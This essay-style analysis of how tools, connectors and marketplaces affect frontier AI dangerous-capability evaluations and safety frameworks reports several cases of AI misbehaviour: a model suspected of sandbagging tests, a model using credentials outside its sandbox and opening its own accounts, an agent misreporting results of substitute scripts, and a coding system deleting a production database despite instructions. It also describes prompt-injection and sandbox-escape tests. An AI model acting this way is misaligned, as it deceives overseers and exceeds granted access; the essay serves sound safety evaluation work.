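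A real attacker could help the model in ways those experts could not, such as by warning it away from a dead end. OpenAI acknowledges that its results are a lower bound and that longer runs or different scaffolds could elicit more capability.

Developers have good reasons to keep a test environment bare. OpenAI ran ExploitGym offline and stopped the model from installing software, partly to prevent shortcuts and partly to make escape harder. Even a small environment can leak answers. In a biology test that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to pick out the working proteins from a group of five. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred that only one worked from a setting in the test software with "single_true" in its name. A live mailbox or a web browser would offer many more accidental clues.

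### What the thresholds count

A model meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

Ready-made tools matter little for the condition about unknown flaws, because it requires the model to develop the exploit. A weaker model that ran an exploit written by Astra could do the same damage without meeting the condition, so the rating doesn't cover that risk. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, below Critical. On flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, Sol succeeded at most 5.5% of the time, compared with 31.5% for Astra. Those scores fairly compare the two models' skill at writing exploits, but they don't measure what Sol could do with a library of exploits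 that Astra had already written.

The level below, High, includes automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Tools could make much more difference there, as the Incalmo toolkit did for small models. But Sol and the even cheaper GPT-6 Luna are already rated High, so a toolkit would not change their rating.

In OpenAI's biology results, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol scored between 0.528 and 0.534 on the protein-prediction test, far above the 0.288 of a simple baseline but below OpenAI's threshold of 0.600. When models of different strength get nearly the same score with the same tools, the limit may lie in the tools or the data, as it did on ChemToolAgent's specialised problems. OpenAI could check by repeating the test with better prediction software. If the score rose, a new tool could take a model over the threshold without any change to the model.

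Astra missed the threshold for mutation forecasting even though OpenAI supplied specialised biological models as well as general software. It also did slightly worse than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports no run without the specialised models, so it is unclear whether they helped.

### Where connectors do appear

OpenAI tests connected agents, but mostly for safe behaviour. One set of tests measures whether the model avoids harmful actions in conversations where plugins are connected. OpenAI used to report a separate test of whether instructions hidden in connector data could hijack the model. It dropped that test because recent models almost always pass.

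These tests measure whether an agent with connectors will refuse a bad request or resist an outsider, but not how much harm the agent could do if somebody got past its refusals. OpenAI's account of how cyberattacks might happen includes a user who combines harmless-looking steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". The company monitors customers for such combinations, but its published capability tests do not include them.

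GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, has the same ratings for cyber and biology. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, it is also the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for self-improvement. OpenAI's biology tests found little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Thezvi suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. Differences in tools or prompts could also produce such a gap, and comparing final scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

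### The model tested and the model sold

The tested model often differs from the product in a second way, because developers remove safeguards to see what the model can do. For the biology tests closest to its Critical threshold, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse. In other biology tests, it counted each refusal as a correct answer. Counting refusals this way raised Astra's score on one set of 60 questions from 63% to 90%, past the 80% threshold.

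Anthropic sells the same model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, with different safeguards. If a customer asks Fable for help with a penetration test, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Opus 5 answers most biology research requests in Fable's place, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations can apply for access to Mythos, and enterprise customers can also use it through a product that scans their code for flaws.

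Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives Mythos's scores for the cyber and protein-design tests. For example, Mythos rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws. A Fable buyer can't get that performance without defeating the safeguards, but can connect Fable to a mailbox, a customer database and a payment service.

So the tested system refuses less often than the product and usually has fewer connections. The first difference tends to raise measured capability and the second tends to lower it, but they do not cancel out. A developer is right to test without safeguards when it wants to know what someone who stole the model or successfully jailbroke it could do. Such people would also bring their own tools, so the same reasoning equally supports adding connectors to the test.

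Small changes in set-up can affect performance even among a developer's own products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions a version of GPT-6.2 Astra configured for lawyers that scores higher on a legal benchmark than the standard version. OpenAI does not explain in the announcement how much of the gain comes from tools.

### Anthropic's tests with people and products

Anthropic's biology rating now depends on a demanding threshold called CB-2. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the tests behind the rating for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic already assumes that several Claude models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 therefore concerns whether a model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers.

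Part of the evidence for Mythos 5.2 came from an exercise that gave teams 16 hours to work on a difficult scenario with the model. The commentator thezvi quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In the biological scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold.

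The teams also reported "significant operational issues", which Anthropic linked to particular product surfaces and tool use, not necessarily to the model's ability. If awkward tools took up several of a team's 16 hours, the exercise underestimated what the same people could do with better ones. Anthropic also found that the model judged novelty badly and relied on papers that were only loosely relevant, which better tools would not fix. Repeating the exercise with repaired tools would show which problem mattered more.

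Anthropic's threshold for AI research takes tools into account almost automatically, because it concerns how much AI speeds up the company's own progress, and Anthropic's researchers use its models with all their internal software. The threshold is a factor of 2. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 2.3. Anthropic first decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold. A day after the release, it stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

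However, METR's estimate concerned a newer internal model, and the early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. A measure of the whole workplace also can't show how much of the gain comes from the model and how much from its tools.

In one large test of authority, Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox. The models could solve most of these only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, the model that opened its own email and registry accounts in the incident described earlier. The test measures how often a model takes access nobody gave it, but doesn't cover how it uses access its user has granted.

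### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with a new set of tools that combined the web research of an earlier product, a browser the model could see and click, a terminal with limited network access, and connectors to outside services. OpenAI treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, a rating it had not given to any earlier release.

OpenAI defined the threshold as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It wrote in the agent's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it switched on the matching safeguards as a precaution, including monitoring of biology conversations.

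The card also reports that when the agent had trouble running the main biological design programs, it often wrote substitute scripts and then misreported the results. A specialist might have noticed, but a novice would probably have wasted time on the results. The agent could code a replacement but lacked the expertise to know it was wrong, much like the models in SkillsBench that wrote confident but mistaken skills for themselves.

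The rating applied to the model and its tools together, so it can't show how much each contributed to crossing the threshold. The timing suggests that the underlying models were approaching it anyway. OpenAI had warned in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In August, it gave the same rating to GPT-5 Thinking, which was a new model rather than a new set of tools.

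If the tools affected the rating, general ones such as browsing and a terminal probably mattered most. They could plausibly help with the research and analysis that the biology tests measure, which a calendar connector could not.

### Dots, fourteen months later

By contrast, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card when it launched Dots, which run on Astra, on 29 September 2026. OpenAI describes Dots as building on existing capabilities and presents the appendix as a supplement to the model's results.

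The tests in the appendix are mostly about authority. In one, each agent received 500 simulated emails, 166 of which tried to make it reveal private information, forward mail or divert a payment. No attack worked in 100 runs. This is a good result against a persistent attacker, though the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as 3% a run.

Another test gave the agent a series of tasks with different permissions, which it had to infer from business records and context. OpenAI found no severe breaches. Moderate ones, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten in between. A test of the bare model on a single task would have missed this risk, which is probably the card's best example of one that comes from the product.

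OpenAI had less reason to reconsider its ratings than in 2025, because Astra was already at the top level for cyber and no connector could raise it further. Its biology rating could still rise from High to Critical. OpenAI lists five bottlenecks on the way to a Critical biological threat: creative ideas, novel design, laboratory help, operational help and laboratory automation. All four of its current tests for that level concern novel design. Connectors seem most likely to help with operations and automation, for instance by letting an agent deal with suppliers or run equipment, so these tests would probably miss the effect of an important new connector.

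### When the companies' frameworks call for a new test

The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ in what triggers retesting. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the same three areas as the Astra card. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI commits to estimating what an adversary could get out of a model with the best scaffolds available at the time, using a version of the model that rarely refuses.

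OpenAI's framework also has the clearest rule about products. It covers every new frontier model and any agent that substantially extends what OpenAI's systems can do. It also covers changes to the conditions under which people use an existing model, such as "significant new features", if they make the earlier assessment out of date. ChatGPT agent easily qualifies. A store with thousands of apps might too, but adding one more app to the store would not.

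The rule depends on OpenAI's own actions. If someone outside the company publishes an MCP server that works with Codex, OpenAI has not changed how it offers the model, but its earlier assessment could still become outdated.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require assessments based partly on elapsed time. Under the second version, Anthropic had to carry out a full assessment when a model became much more capable, and also when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. It measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect. Better scaffolds and tools made outside the company would have counted eventually. Testers also had to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker would have.

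The third version, from February 2026, puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk. According to hugobowne's summary, *Section 2*, Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models together. If a new model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic must discuss how it affects the last report. A new model is still the main reason to reassess risk, but regular reports also give Anthropic an occasion to ask what people have since connected to models already in use.

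The wording of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the argument for testing systems. Google DeepMind says it tries to give a model "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations", so that the tests also cover systems that others are likely to build with it. Under the September 2025 framework, it reassesses a later version of a model if that version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. These criteria could include a gain from tools, but they apply to new versions of a model, and adding a connector does not create one.

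All three companies therefore accept that tests should include tools, but they are much less definite about which ones, and none names connectors or marketplaces. A company could meet its own standard by giving the model a good shell and a well-written prompt. That might be the right choice for a strong coding model and a threshold about writing exploits, but it would be a poor one for a threshold that depends on spending money or getting people to act.

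### California and the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing and following a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. The law does not prescribe the tests or the tools, so what it requires of a company on tools depends on what the company's own framework promises.

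A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must also explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified. A company could choose to count new tools as a modification, but the phrase most naturally refers to the model itself. A developer that opens a marketplace without changing the model's weights would therefore have a strong argument that it need not publish a new report. Its own framework may impose a stronger obligation. If OpenAI has promised to reassess a model after adding significant new features, and the law requires it to keep its published promises, then opening a large enough marketplace could indirectly create a legal duty to reassess the model.

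Federal guidance is voluntary. In January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, published a second draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. It advises developers to base their tests on what malicious actors could realistically do with a model, including improving it with other resources. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, published a draft on automated benchmarks in January 2026. Its advice on planning and reporting tests covers test settings, which for an agent include its scaffold and tools. Neither draft requires developers to repeat a test when the tools change.

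### The European Code of Practice

The European Union comes closest to requiring what an evaluator of connected agents would want. Its AI Act places duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

Signatories must elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the misusers they worry about could. Their elicitation must also match how they expect people to use the model, with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". To decide what to expect, they must consider the products they plan to build and the ways they know people already use similar models.

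This would demand a lot of OpenAI for its next model. OpenAI already offers connectors in Dots, so it can't treat them as unexpected. It could argue that a shell with web access is equivalent to connectors for a test of exploit writing, and the evidence from shell agents would support that. The argument is weaker for fraud or for buying restricted goods. Outsiders can't easily judge how developers deal with this, because developers send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office and don't have to publish them in full.

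The Code also requires a signatory to update its report and repeat its risk assessment after release if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include material changes in what the model can do through "access to additional tools" and in the systems people build it into. Signatories also run lighter tests during development and use, at points they choose in advance, and the Code suggests new affordances as one reason for choosing a point.

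Under this text, a new connector can be a reason to test again, which the other documents don't say explicitly. The developer still has a lot of discretion over which changes count as "material". Stein counted thousands of new public servers in little more than a year, and nobody would expect a fresh assessment for each one. But a developer that considered each connector separately might never find a material change, even if hundreds of them together had given its agents access to banks, shops and laboratories.

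Suppose a volunteer publishes a server that lets any agent rent computers and pay for them from a cryptocurrency wallet. The volunteer has no duty under the Code or SB 53, because neither applies to people who only write tools. The developers of the models that will use the server do have duties, but the European duty begins only when they have grounds to believe something has changed. A developer that never checks the public directories will seldom have such grounds.

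## Ways to build deployment tools into an evaluation

Signatories to the European code must test a model with tool access equivalent to what its users will have, but evaluators still have to decide which tools to install on the test machine. They can give the model every tool a capable attacker could assemble, or only those the product ships with. They can also repeat the same tasks with more and more tools, leave a margin for tools that nobody has built yet, or test again when the tools change. These designs measure different things, and a developer could reasonably use all five.

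### Testing with an attacker's tools

Evaluators first decide which kind of attacker to imitate. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* separates attackers by how well they can draw out a model's abilities, how much they know about the field, and how much computing power they can afford. A lone criminal with a few hundred dollars and a public toolkit calls for a different test from a state group with its own programmers. Evaluators then collect the tools that this attacker could get, improve the agent on practice tasks, freeze the set-up, and run it on held-back tasks. If they tuned the agent on the test tasks, the tools might work better on the test than in real use, which was a weakness of OSWorld-MCP.

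METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines cover how to handle the failures that remain. Some are "spurious", such as an agent fetching web pages with shell commands when it has a browser. Evaluators should fix these or count the run as a success. Others are "real", meaning they have no obvious fix, such as the model misunderstanding a difficult concept. Trade-offs fall in between, because a fix helps one task but might harm others. Evaluators finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to do dramatically better. METR called the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

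METR also counts a missing tool as a real limitation if the ideal tool would take a lot of work to create or identify. Marketplaces weaken that rule because evaluators may be right to count a failure as a real limitation in March, but by June somebody may have published the tool that fixes it.

An attacker can improve an agent cheaply even without new tools. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36, and no help from outside experts or stronger models. Their agent ran on the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder and solved capture-the-flag puzzles, which require finding a hidden string, usually by exploiting a flaw. The attacker could allow the agent more attempts or more steps per attempt, have the model rewrite its prompt after each failure,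 train it on its own successes, or have it redesign its own workflow.

The original agent solved 58% of the test puzzles in a single attempt. The best of these methods raised that to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Part of the gain came from trying again. If every puzzle had a 58% chance of success, two attempts at each would solve 82% of them. Repetition helps less in practice because real puzzles vary in difficulty. Rewriting the prompt worked better than plain repetition.

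An attacker can retry freely against a program copied to their own machine, but not against a login page that locks after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the two situations separately. They also advise evaluators to keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and to show that it has stopped, though many published tests do neither.

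This design suits thresholds for deliberate misuse, because it estimates what an attacker could do rather than what one product allows. It requires skilled people, and the evaluators must keep the resulting attack toolkit secure. A high score may reflect the toolkit more than the model. Evaluators can check this by giving the same tools to a much weaker model or a simple script. If that control also succeeds, an attacker would not need the new model. In the Incalmo study, Caldera served as such a control and did not succeed.

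More tooling does not always help. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) compared its own purpose-built hacking agents with Claude Code on 30 web puzzles. Claude Code solved 19, about as many as the specialised agents, and all of them struggled with the same kinds of puzzle. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, 2026) re-analysed 180 runs of a hacking agent that used MCP tools and had between 591 and 36,001 tokens of documentation. Results with the least and the most documentation differed by 8.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Chacko suggests that the tools' strict, immediate feedback already corrected the agent, so written advice had little to add. With so few runs, a modest benefit remains possible. It seems sensible to start with a good general agent and add specialist tools where it fails, instead of installing everything available.

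### Testing the product as shipped

Evaluators can use the product's own scaffold, connectors, safeguards and default permissions, with test accounts full of invented data. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government AI institutes. The exercise shows how to build such accounts and tools, although it used a simple scaffold rather than a commercial product.

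The exercise covered fraud and leaks of private information. Sometimes the user asked for something harmful, and sometimes a harmless task led the agent to a file with planted instructions. The tests for leaks also included ambiguous requests, such as sending information to a person who shares a name with someone else. The testers turned questions from chatbot benchmarks into orders, so "how can I do this" became "do this for me". They also wrote imitation tools that returned results without taking real actions. In some of the original datasets, a language model had simulated the tools. That approach is flexible, but the results change from run to run, so the testers wrote fixed versions by hand.

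The tests measured safe behaviour, so an agent passed a harmful task by refusing it. A very capable agent could therefore have a high pass rate because it refuses well. A developer that also wants to measure capability should record separately whether the agent refused, tried and failed, or succeeded.

Product tests are the best way to find accidents. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) mentions a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Permission to write to the database was enough to cause this, without an attacker or specialist toolkit, so a test with a read-only copy would have missed the danger. Chen and colleagues point out that two sets of actions can look equally expressive but differ in how much damage a mistake does and how easily someone can reverse it. Evaluators should therefore record each tool's permissions,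 the approvals it requires and whether its actions can be undone.

Evaluators would struggle to test every combination of apps. OpenAI's Dots connect to more than 4,000 apps, which makes about eight million pairs. If evaluators sorted the apps into a dozen functions, such as reading private messages, paying people and changing records, they would have only 66 pairs of functions to cover. They could then test a few apps from each group, though this would miss dangers peculiar to an app they left out.

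A more basic limitation is that attackers don't have to use the product as shipped. A good result in this test is evidence that ordinary customers can use the product safely, but it can't show that the model is below a threshold for misuse.

### Repeating the tasks with more and more tools

Evaluators can also run the same tasks at several levels of tooling and publish all the scores. Suppose they write 100 tasks to test whether an agent could keep itself running without help. Sixty of them, such as restoring a backup on a new machine, need no account. The other 40, such as renting a server, require the agent to sign in or pay. These invented figures are the number of tasks each model completes.

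| What the agent has | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2 | 5 |
| A shell | 10 | 42 |
| A shell and standard tools | 18 | 45 |
| All of these and a specialist toolkit | 42 | 48 |
| All of these, with simulated accounts and money | 66 | 82 |

If a report gives only a score of 42 out of 100, readers can't tell whether it came from the weak model with a toolkit or the strong model with just a shell. The two cases call for different precautions because the weak model would lose most of its ability without the toolkit, while the strong model hardly needs it and is limited mainly by its lack of accounts. If the developer had set a threshold of 40 and tested only with a shell, the weak model would have seemed safely below it, even though it completes 66 tasks with everything connected.

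An example protocol from METR (2024) shows how much a single score can leave out, even when the tools stay the same. It condenses a model's results into a time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model can handle. One of METR's illustrative models has a horizon of 8.2 hours but fails every task longer than 16 hours, while another has a horizon of 2.8 hours but completes 20% of the month-long tasks. The second model may be more dangerous despite its lower score, because tasks at the month-long level include writing a worm that turns a network into a botnet.

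### Separating skill from authority

In the invented example, the weak model completed 24 more tasks and the strong model 34 more when evaluators added accounts and money. These gains can't all be attributed to authority, because how much each addition seems to contribute depends on the order in which evaluators add them. Another set of runs, with accounts but no toolkit, shows the effect of order.

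| Added to a shell and standard tools | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 45 |
| Toolkit only | 42 | 48 |
| Accounts only | 24 | 77 |
| Both | 66 | 82 |

Without the toolkit, accounts let the weak model complete only six more tasks, because it can sign in but can't do much afterwards. They let the strong model complete 32 more tasks without the toolkit and 34 more with it. If we average over the two orders in which the toolkit and accounts can be added, the weak model's gain is mostly from skill, with 33 extra tasks credited to the toolkit and 15 to the accounts. The strong model's gain is mostly from authority, with 4 extra tasks credited to the toolkit and 33 to the accounts.

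A connector usually supplies both authority and stored skill. To separate them, evaluators can run the agent with the connector but an invalid credential, then with a valid credential but no connector, so that it has to write its own client, and finally with both the connector and a valid credential. The improvement from the first run to the third measures authority, and the improvement from the second to the third measures stored skill.

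If an agent completes a task that requires an account before the evaluators have given it one, they should also check whether it opened one itself, as Mythos 5 did.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind, which compared two versions of CyberStrike, an automated hacking system, one with 115 tools and one with 30. In the larger version, the share of calls that went to its more specialised security tools rose from 19.6% on easy tasks to 40.6% on hard ones. In the smaller version, it stayed below 8% on easy and medium tasks. The smaller version tended to write Python to replace the functions it lacked, which was associated with less reliable results and narrower coverage. If agents use specialist tools mainly on hard tasks, evaluations based on easy tasks will understate what those tools add.

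Testing at every level multiplies the number of runs. At AISI's estimate of $85 a run for Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, ten attempts at each of five levels would cost $4,250, but building a convincing bank, shop and cloud provider would probably cost much more. With 100 tasks, a score near 42 is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the strong model's three-point gains could be noise. Comparing the levels task by task and repeating runs both reduce that uncertainty.

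The levels are somewhat arbitrary, since one laboratory's "standard tools" may be another's specialist toolkit. Scores are comparable only if evaluators publish the exact tools, versions and permissions. Agent-safety benchmarks have a similar problem. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 of them, found that most used sandboxes and a restricted set of tools, and proposed minimum standards for reporting such choices. A model may also behave differently with simulated money than with a real account if it recognises that the money is fake.

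### Leaving a margin for future tools

All of these tests use tools that already exist. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should treat the results as a lower bound and act before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. They reviewed ways of improving a finished model, including tools, prompts and scaffolds, and expressed each improvement as the extra training needed to match it. If a model trained with computing power C does as well with a tool as a model trained with C′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

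For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On some tests it beat GPT-3, which took at least 20 times as much computing power to train, so tool use gave a gain of more than 20. Teaching it to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computing power as its original training. Most of the techniques in the review had gains above five, though Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single figure.

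Compute-equivalent gain cannot measure the effect of giving an agent new authority. Davidson and colleagues note that the measure has no meaning when no model could do the task without the enhancement. More training cannot give a model access to money, so a margin based on compute-equivalent gains would not cover a new payment connector.

A developer can build in a safety margin by setting a low bar for counting a model as capable. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Davidson and colleagues cite, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the threshold as met if it passed half the tasks. METR's example protocol instead adjusts the measured score for later improvements before comparing it with a threshold. It sorts tasks into levels, with tasks at each level four times as long as those at the previous one. It then adds up the success rates at each level to get L, and calculates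 the horizon in hours as 4ᴸ/60.

One of METR's illustrative models completes 50% of tasks that take a person one to four hours and 10% of those that take four to sixteen hours. Its L is about 3.34 and its horizon is 1.7 hours. If a new tool raised those rates to 80% and 40%, L would rise to 3.94 and the horizon to 3.9 hours. If the developer's threshold were three hours, a margin set without accounting for such tools would be too small.

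It is uncertain how large the margin should be. In an early experiment, METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 general tasks. OpenAI's additional training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR's better tools, prompts and method of choosing actions then raised it to 38%, but this second gain was not statistically significant. METR (2026) later compared its fairly simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which their developers had optimised for their own models. It found no significant difference between the scaffolds in the time horizon of either Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

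These results are a good reason not to add a huge margin for every new coding scaffold. They provide little evidence about connectors, because METR did not add live accounts or choose its tasks to represent dangerous work. With the Incalmo toolkit, by contrast, small models went from failing to succeeding on most networks.

A developer could estimate the margin by measuring how much past tools improved a model's score. METR's elicitation guidelines recommend checking later whether an earlier projection was right. To do this, the developer could give last year's model this year's tools and repeat last year's test. If the score rose by 12 points and the developer retests every six months, the developer might allow six points for new tools plus something for measurement error. The next year's tools could help more than the past year's did, but a generous margin places restrictions on models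 that may never become dangerous.

Developers disclose little about how they make this choice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 25% for its explanation of how its capability assessments account for later enhancements, and asked for details of the enhancements and forecasts used to set its safety buffer.

### Testing again when the tools change

A safety margin in an evaluation eventually runs out as the deployment changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a deployment may gain tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. Evaluators therefore have to decide which changes matter.

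METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how an evaluator can carry an earlier finding forward. METR judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, partly because it had "no risk-critical changes to affordances". Had OpenAI released the same model with a funded wallet, that part of the argument would have failed, even with identical coding scores. A developer could write such conditions into every evaluation and name the changes that would end its validity. Reasonable triggers include:

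- a connector that gives agents a new kind of authority, such as spending money or operating laboratory equipment;
- a shell or browser in a product that previously had only narrow tools;
- a change in default permissions that lets agents act without approval;
- a public toolkit that lets a weaker model complete tasks it used to fail;
- many small additions since the last full evaluation.

The last trigger needs a fixed starting point, because comparing this month's tools only with last month's would hide gradual growth.

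Evaluators can use their records to decide what to rerun. Under METR's guidelines, they should record why each unsuccessful run failed. Some of those notes will describe a missing tool, such as "no way to pay the supplier" or "could not read this file format". When someone publishes the missing tool, the evaluators can repeat just those tasks. A few successes would justify a full test. This takes much less work than repeating the full test every month, but it won't detect a tool that makes a new plan possible, so the developer still needs occasional open-ended testing.

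Retesting also takes time, and attackers can use a new tool on the day it appears, so the margin has to cover that delay. Under one framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the developer may test more often or change its alert threshold if progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate.

### Cases that are hard to test

Developers of **open-weight models** can't tighten their safeguards after release, and product tests are of limited use to them because every user can assemble a different product. They need to test with an attacker's tools before publishing the weights, and should also allow for further training. Wei and colleagues improved their model on unseen puzzles by training it on just 33 of its own successful runs. No safety margin can cover every tool invented during the model's life, so retesting after release still helps defenders prepare.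 The danger doesn't grow indefinitely, though, because attackers will eventually have better models to choose from.

**Agents that write their own tools** need time to build them during the test. Evaluators can give an agent practice tasks, storage and a budget, save the tools it builds, and then give them to fresh copies of the agent for the real test. Wei and colleagues did something similar when Qwen redesigned its own workflow. Some of the new workflows were better than the original, but the results were erratic. Evaluators should also try the finished tools with weaker models, because El Agente Forjador showed that tools built by one model can help another.

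**Private connectors** don't appear in public directories, but the developer of a hosted model can see the tool descriptions each customer's scaffold sends to the model. With its customers' agreement, a developer could count how many agents have payment tools or laboratory equipment without examining how the agents use them. Evaluators could then build imitation tools with the same functions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that monitoring how people use a model could reduce the need for large margins. Such monitoring doesn't work for a model that customers run on their own computers.

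The last difficulty is **a test environment with more access than its designers listed**. In the July 2026 incidents, some agents had internet access even though they had been told in their prompts that they didn't. Before each test, evaluators should try to reach outside addresses, software registries and neighbouring systems from the test machine, and search it for forgotten credentials. Afterwards, they can compare the network logs with the declared tools. A score obtained with undeclared access reflects a higher level of tooling than the evaluation report lists. The pre-test checks find only routes that evaluators thought to try, so a strong agent may still find another.

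### Checks by tool providers and marketplaces

Model developers can't do all of this work alone, because they may never see the tools that an open-weight model uses. A payment company, however, sees every payment that passes through it. It can cap the amount, require a person's approval, identify the account holder and freeze suspicious transfers, whether the request came from GPT, Claude or a model running on someone's own computer.

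Marketplaces can also require tool developers to state what a tool changes, what permissions it needs and whether its effects are reversible. They can test a new tool alongside others that users commonly connect to the same agent, and notify model developers when a tool gives agents a new kind of authority. Governments have begun exploring this sort of monitoring. Stein tracked payment tools as part of a trial with the UK government's financial authorities, and suggests that the spread of narrow tools such as password crackers could give early warning of changes in what criminals can do.

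One objection to marketplace controls is that an attacker with a shell and a browser can bypass the marketplace. By February 2026, general tools accounted for about half of the MCP downloads in Stein's data. CyberStrike wrote Python when it lacked specialist tools, and Claude Code did as well as purpose-built hacking agents. Removing a toolkit from a marketplace would hinder strong models less than weak ones, and people could still copy it from elsewhere, as they did with ARTEX. Strict rules could also drive developers of legitimate security tools away from the marketplaces that check those tools.

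A general tool doesn't get around every check, however. An agent that can't find a bank's connector may use the bank's website instead, but it still needs an account, and the bank can still refuse a transfer. The same is true of cloud providers and laboratory suppliers. Checks at these services are therefore likely to be harder to bypass than checks on connectors. These checks offer much less protection against an attack that needs only code and a network connection, or against an agent that has stolen a legitimate customer's credentials.
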